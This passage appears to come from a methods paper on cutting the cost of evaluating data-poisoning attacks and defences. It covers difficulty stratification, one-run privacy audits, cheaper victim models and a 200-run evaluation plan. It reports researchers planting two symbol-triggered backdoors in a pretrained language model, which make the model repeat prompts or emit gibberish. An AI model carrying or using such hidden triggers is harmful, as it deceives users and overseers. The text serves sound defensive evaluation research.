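If researchers can predict which targets are hard, they can use stratified sampling to avoid drawing too many easy or hard ones by chance. They divide the test images into groups of similar difficulty and draw from each group in proportion to its size. This removes the variance between groups but leaves the variance within them. If success varies roughly linearly with difficulty, the share of variance removed is about $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two.

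EPA, the measure based on how often a clean model classifies an image correctly during training, had a correlation of −0.144 with the success of gradient matching. Stratifying by EPA would therefore save about 2% of the runs. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, and the saving would be about 26%. Both estimates come from 200 random airplane images. Given sampling error alone, the saving could be anywhere from almost zero to 8% for gradient matching and from 16% to 37% for Bullseye Polytope.

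EPA also requires training clean models. Xu and colleagues trained 100 on CIFAR-10, which takes about as much computation as 100 victim runs. EPA saves that many victim runs only if the experiments would otherwise need about 385 runs at a 26% reduction, or 5,000 at a 2% reduction. The scores can be reused for every attack and defence on the same dataset, so they could be published once as part of a shared benchmark.

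The correlation can understate the benefit when the relationship is curved. Xu and colleagues used a different network, VGG-13, and tried to get images with high, middle and low EPA classified as "bird". Gradient matching succeeded in 21.9%, 78.1% and 100% of runs, while Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 0%, 0% and 65.6%. Dividing targets into a few groups by EPA rank would capture such jumps better than fitting a straight line. However, the percentages are consistent with only about four targets per group, and two of the groups were the extremes of the ranking.

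Xu and colleagues also propose a measure called "poisoning distance", which needs fewer clean models. It is the smallest single step in a trained clean network's weights, in the direction that favours the attacker's label, that makes the network give the target that label. They average it over eight networks. Unlike EPA, it can distinguish between wrong labels for the same image. Within groups of images with similar EPA, it separated easy attacks from hard ones better than EPA did. They don't report its correlation with success on random targets, so the number of runs it would save is unknown.

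### Several experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments during the pretraining of a single language model. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments changed 1.8%. Training took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Ten separate runs would have taken ten times as many GPU-hours. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

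In earlier work on poisoning, each attack had its own model. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated that work in one of their experiments, but planted two backdoors in the same model, each triggered by a different repeated symbol. One backdoor made the model repeat the user's prompt and used 0.1% of the training data. The other made it write gibberish and used 0.01%. Both worked, and without the triggers the model behaved much like one trained without the experiments.

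The main risk is that one experiment changes the result of another. To test for this, Bordt and Pawelczyk continued training a partly trained model for 100 steps, with about 1% of the data coming from a single experiment, and then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment, then ran a final test that included all the experiments at once.

The method detected interactions where they were expected. Training on answers to the science benchmark ARC-Easy raised accuracy on the related benchmark ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. The researchers found no significant interactions between the experiments themselves.

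A hundred steps from one checkpoint may not reveal interactions that build up slowly over a full run. The test also couldn't include one experiment on memorisation, which required keeping certain texts out of the training data from the start. The two backdoors were counted as one experiment, so the test doesn't show whether they affect each other. Researchers who want to test many triggers together would have to check this themselves.

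Even if the experiments don't interact, one training run samples only one seed. Bordt and Pawelczyk gave the main model the same starting weights and data order as their comparison model to isolate the effect of the experiments, so all ten results come from one set of starting weights and one data order. They take a study of fifty pretraining runs by van der Wal and colleagues as evidence that pretraining is surprisingly stable across seeds, but stable general performance doesn't guarantee that a particular backdoor is equally stable.

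Suppose one run contains $K$ attacks, each with its own target or trigger, and that the luck of the run gives any two of their outcomes a correlation of $\lambda$. For estimating the average success rate, the design effect then makes the run worth

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\lambda}$$

separate runs with one attack each. With ten attacks, that is 10 runs if $\lambda$ is zero, 5.3 if it is 0.1 and 1.8 if it is 0.5. A single training run can't show which value is right, so a study of this kind should include at least a few seeds.

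The approach suits language models better than models trained on small image datasets. Ten targeted attacks that each poison 1% of CIFAR-10 would together change 10% of the training set, which is very different from testing a single attack. Bordt and Pawelczyk say that the approach works best when small changes to the data have large effects on the outcome, and that experiments on similar behaviours need care.

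### From thousands of runs to one in privacy auditing

Privacy researchers have moved from auditing with many poisoned training runs to auditing with one. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Proofs give an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, and audits give a lower limit by measuring how much a model reveals about its training data.

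In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea used data poisoning for such audits. They trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on poisoned data to find the best threshold for telling the two groups apart, then trained 500 more of each to measure how well that threshold worked. One audit therefore took 2,000 models, which was feasible because the models were tiny.

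The estimated lower limit on $\varepsilon$ is $\ln(p_1/p_0)/k$, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of poisoned and clean models that the test labels as poisoned, and $k$ is the number of examples in the poison. To allow for chance, Jagielski and colleagues replaced the two shares with Clopper-Pearson limits, which caps the estimate. If the test is right about all 1,000 models in the final step, a single poisoned example gives a lower limit of only 4.54 at 99% confidence, even for a training method with no privacy at all.

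Their results also show how much random starting weights can lower the audit's result. On images of clothing, with no privacy noise, the audit reached 4.54 when every model started from the same weights. With random starting weights, it reached between 0.10 and 0.79, depending on another training setting. Training accuracy was 96% to 98% throughout. Starting weights mattered less on a second dataset, where the models trained for longer. Fixing the starting weights is legitimate in a privacy audit because the privacy guarantee has to hold for any fixed starting point. A poisoning success rate measured this way would apply only to the chosen starting weights, and a real attacker rarely knows the victim's.

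Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, used many coin flips within one training run instead of repeating the training. They flipped a separate coin for each of a set of test examples, called canaries, to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, they scored every canary, guessed that the highest-scoring ones had been included and the lowest-scoring ones left out, and made no guess about the rest.

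If the training method has privacy level $\varepsilon$, each guess is right with probability at most $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$, ignoring $\delta$. The chance of getting at least a given number of guesses right is then no higher than under a binomial distribution with that probability. For example, if 90 of 100 guesses are right, we can be 95% confident that $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.6. On CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues obtained a lower limit of 1.8 for a model with a theoretical upper limit of 4. The canaries lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

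The trick works because the coin flips are independent even though all the canaries share one training run. In a poisoning evaluation, the random event of interest is often the training run, so more coin flips within one run can't substitute for more runs.

One-run privacy audits have the same weakness. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) show in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that these audits can miss privacy failures that affect only a few examples or happen in only a few runs. For example, an algorithm might reveal its entire input with probability $p$ and otherwise reveal nothing. An auditor with one run would guess correctly with probability $1/2+p/2$ on average, which is 52.5% when $p$ is 5%, barely better than chance. One run could just as easily miss a backdoor that works in one seed out of 20.

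The remaining gap comes from interference, which happens when the effects of many canaries mix in the same output. Keinan and colleagues find that interference is especially important for the usual method of private training. *UniAud* (2025) also notes that one-run audits lose power as test examples are added. Audits with many runs avoid these problems but need hundreds or thousands of models.

By June 2026, *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had improved one-run audits considerably by keeping each canary's score, a graded outcome, instead of reducing it to a guess. For a CIFAR-10 model with a theoretical limit of 8, its lower limit was about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier one-run methods. Unlike the guess-based method of Steinke and colleagues, the new method assumes that the scores follow bell curves and requires the auditor to see the noisy gradient at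 every training step.

### Cheaper victims

Each run can also use less computation. Training for 40 epochs, as Geiping and colleagues did, takes a fifth as long as the 200 epochs that Huang and colleagues used. A language model with 179 million parameters needs about a fifteenth of the computation per token of one with 2.7 billion. In both cases, the success rate measured with less computation may differ from the one researchers want to know.

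In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the backdoor that made a model repeat its prompt still worked at 179 million parameters. But the effects of their experiments generally increased with model size, and one kind of mathematical reasoning appeared only at 546 million parameters or more. A small model can therefore show that an attack is possible, but if the attack fails there, that is weak evidence that a larger model would be safe. Researchers should also craft the poisons for the small model itself. Xu and colleagues warn that poisons crafted on a different model lose much of their strength, which could be mistaken for an effect of size.

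Changes to the training recipe carry a similar risk. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that an attack's success can depend strongly on the optimiser and data augmentation, so a shortcut that changes either can produce a very different result.

Continuing from a checkpoint saves the computation before it, but every victim model then shares the same early training. The measured spread between runs will probably be too small, because it leaves out random variation from that stage. Poison added after a late checkpoint may also have a stronger effect than the same poison spread over the whole of training. Bordt and Pawelczyk found a similar effect when they added faint noise patterns to some of the training text, with later patterns being easier to detect in the finished model. Starting from several checkpoints trained with different seeds would bring back some of the missing variation, but it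 wouldn't correct for the poison's late timing.

Researchers can correct for these differences by running full-cost victims on some of the same cases. Suppose they train cheap victims on $N$ cases and full victims on $n$ of them. They adjust the full success rate for whether the cheap attacks did better or worse on the shared cases than on all of them:

$$\hat\mu=\bar Y_{\text{full}}+\beta\,(\bar X_{\text{all}}-\bar X_{\text{shared}})$$

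Here $\bar Y_{\text{full}}$ is the success rate of the full victims, and the two $\bar X$ terms are the success rates of the low-compute victims on all cases and on the cases shared with the full victims. The slope $\beta$ comes from regressing the full results on the low-compute ones. If their correlation is $r$, the variance is about $1-r^2(1-n/N)$ times the variance from the full victims alone.

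With 20 full victim runs, 200 low-compute runs and a correlation of 0.7 between their results, the estimate is as precise as one from 36 full runs. If each low-compute run takes a twentieth of the compute of a full run, the total is equivalent to 30 full runs, a modest saving. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is only as precise as one from 26 full runs, so it would be better to spend the same compute on 30 full runs. These figures exclude the compute for crafting poisons. For gradient matching, crafting takes about as much compute as a full victim run, so crafting poisons for 180 extra cases would cancel the saving.

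### A plan for 200 victim runs

Suppose researchers have 200 victim runs to test one defence against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. They want to know how often an adapted attack succeeds despite the defence and how much the defence lowers its success rate. They could divide the runs as follows.

| Stage | Cases | Victim runs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of four adapted attacks, with the defence | 10 | 40 |
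| Test the chosen attack with the defence | 70 new ones | 70 |
| Test the same poisons without the defence | The same 70 | 70 |
| Follow up on the results with the defence | Depends on the results | 20 |

In the first stage, the researchers test all four attacks on the same ten targets and choose the attack with the highest average margin. Suppose one attack has a true success rate of 40% and the others 20%. Counting successes on separate targets would identify the best attack 67% of the time. Comparing average margins instead would raise this to about 79% if the margins follow bell curves with equal spread. Also testing every attack on the same targets would raise it to about 92% if half of the variance in margins comes from the targets. The comparison is fair because all the victims train with the same defence.

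The researchers then draw 70 new targets and craft one poisoned dataset for each, leaving out any case where a clean model already gives the attacker's label. Stratifying by EPA would save only one or two of these runs, so it isn't worthwhile. They train the defended victims first and apply only the upper boundary of Wald's test. They can stop and call the defence weak if the attack succeeds twice in the first four runs or three times in the first ten. They could then use the remaining runs to test an improved version of the defence on new cases. If the attack's true success rate against a defence is 5%, that defence has at most a 1 in 19 chance of failing this check.

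If the attack fails on all 70 cases, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 4.2%. This limit is valid despite the early stopping rule, because stopping early can only prevent the researchers from reporting a low limit. Training without the defence on the same 70 cases then shows whether the adapted attack still works. If it succeeds on about 80% of cases without the defence, the experiment can detect a drop of about 19 percentage points with 80% power, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between paired outcomes. Without pairing, the drop would have to be about 22 points.

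The best use of the last 20 runs depends on the results with the defence. If a few attacks succeeded, training more victim models on those poisoned datasets would show whether each dataset works reliably or succeeded by chance. With four such cases, each would get five more runs. The average should exclude these extra runs, because the researchers chose the cases for their success. If no attack succeeded, the 20 runs should test new cases with the defence. If those attacks also failed, the result would be 0 successes in 90 runs, which would lower the upper limit on the success rate to 3.3%.

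The plan requires 110 to 130 poisoned datasets. If crafting one takes about as much computation as one victim run, the whole evaluation takes the equivalent of 310 to 330 runs, plus the clean and defended models that the attacker trains for crafting.
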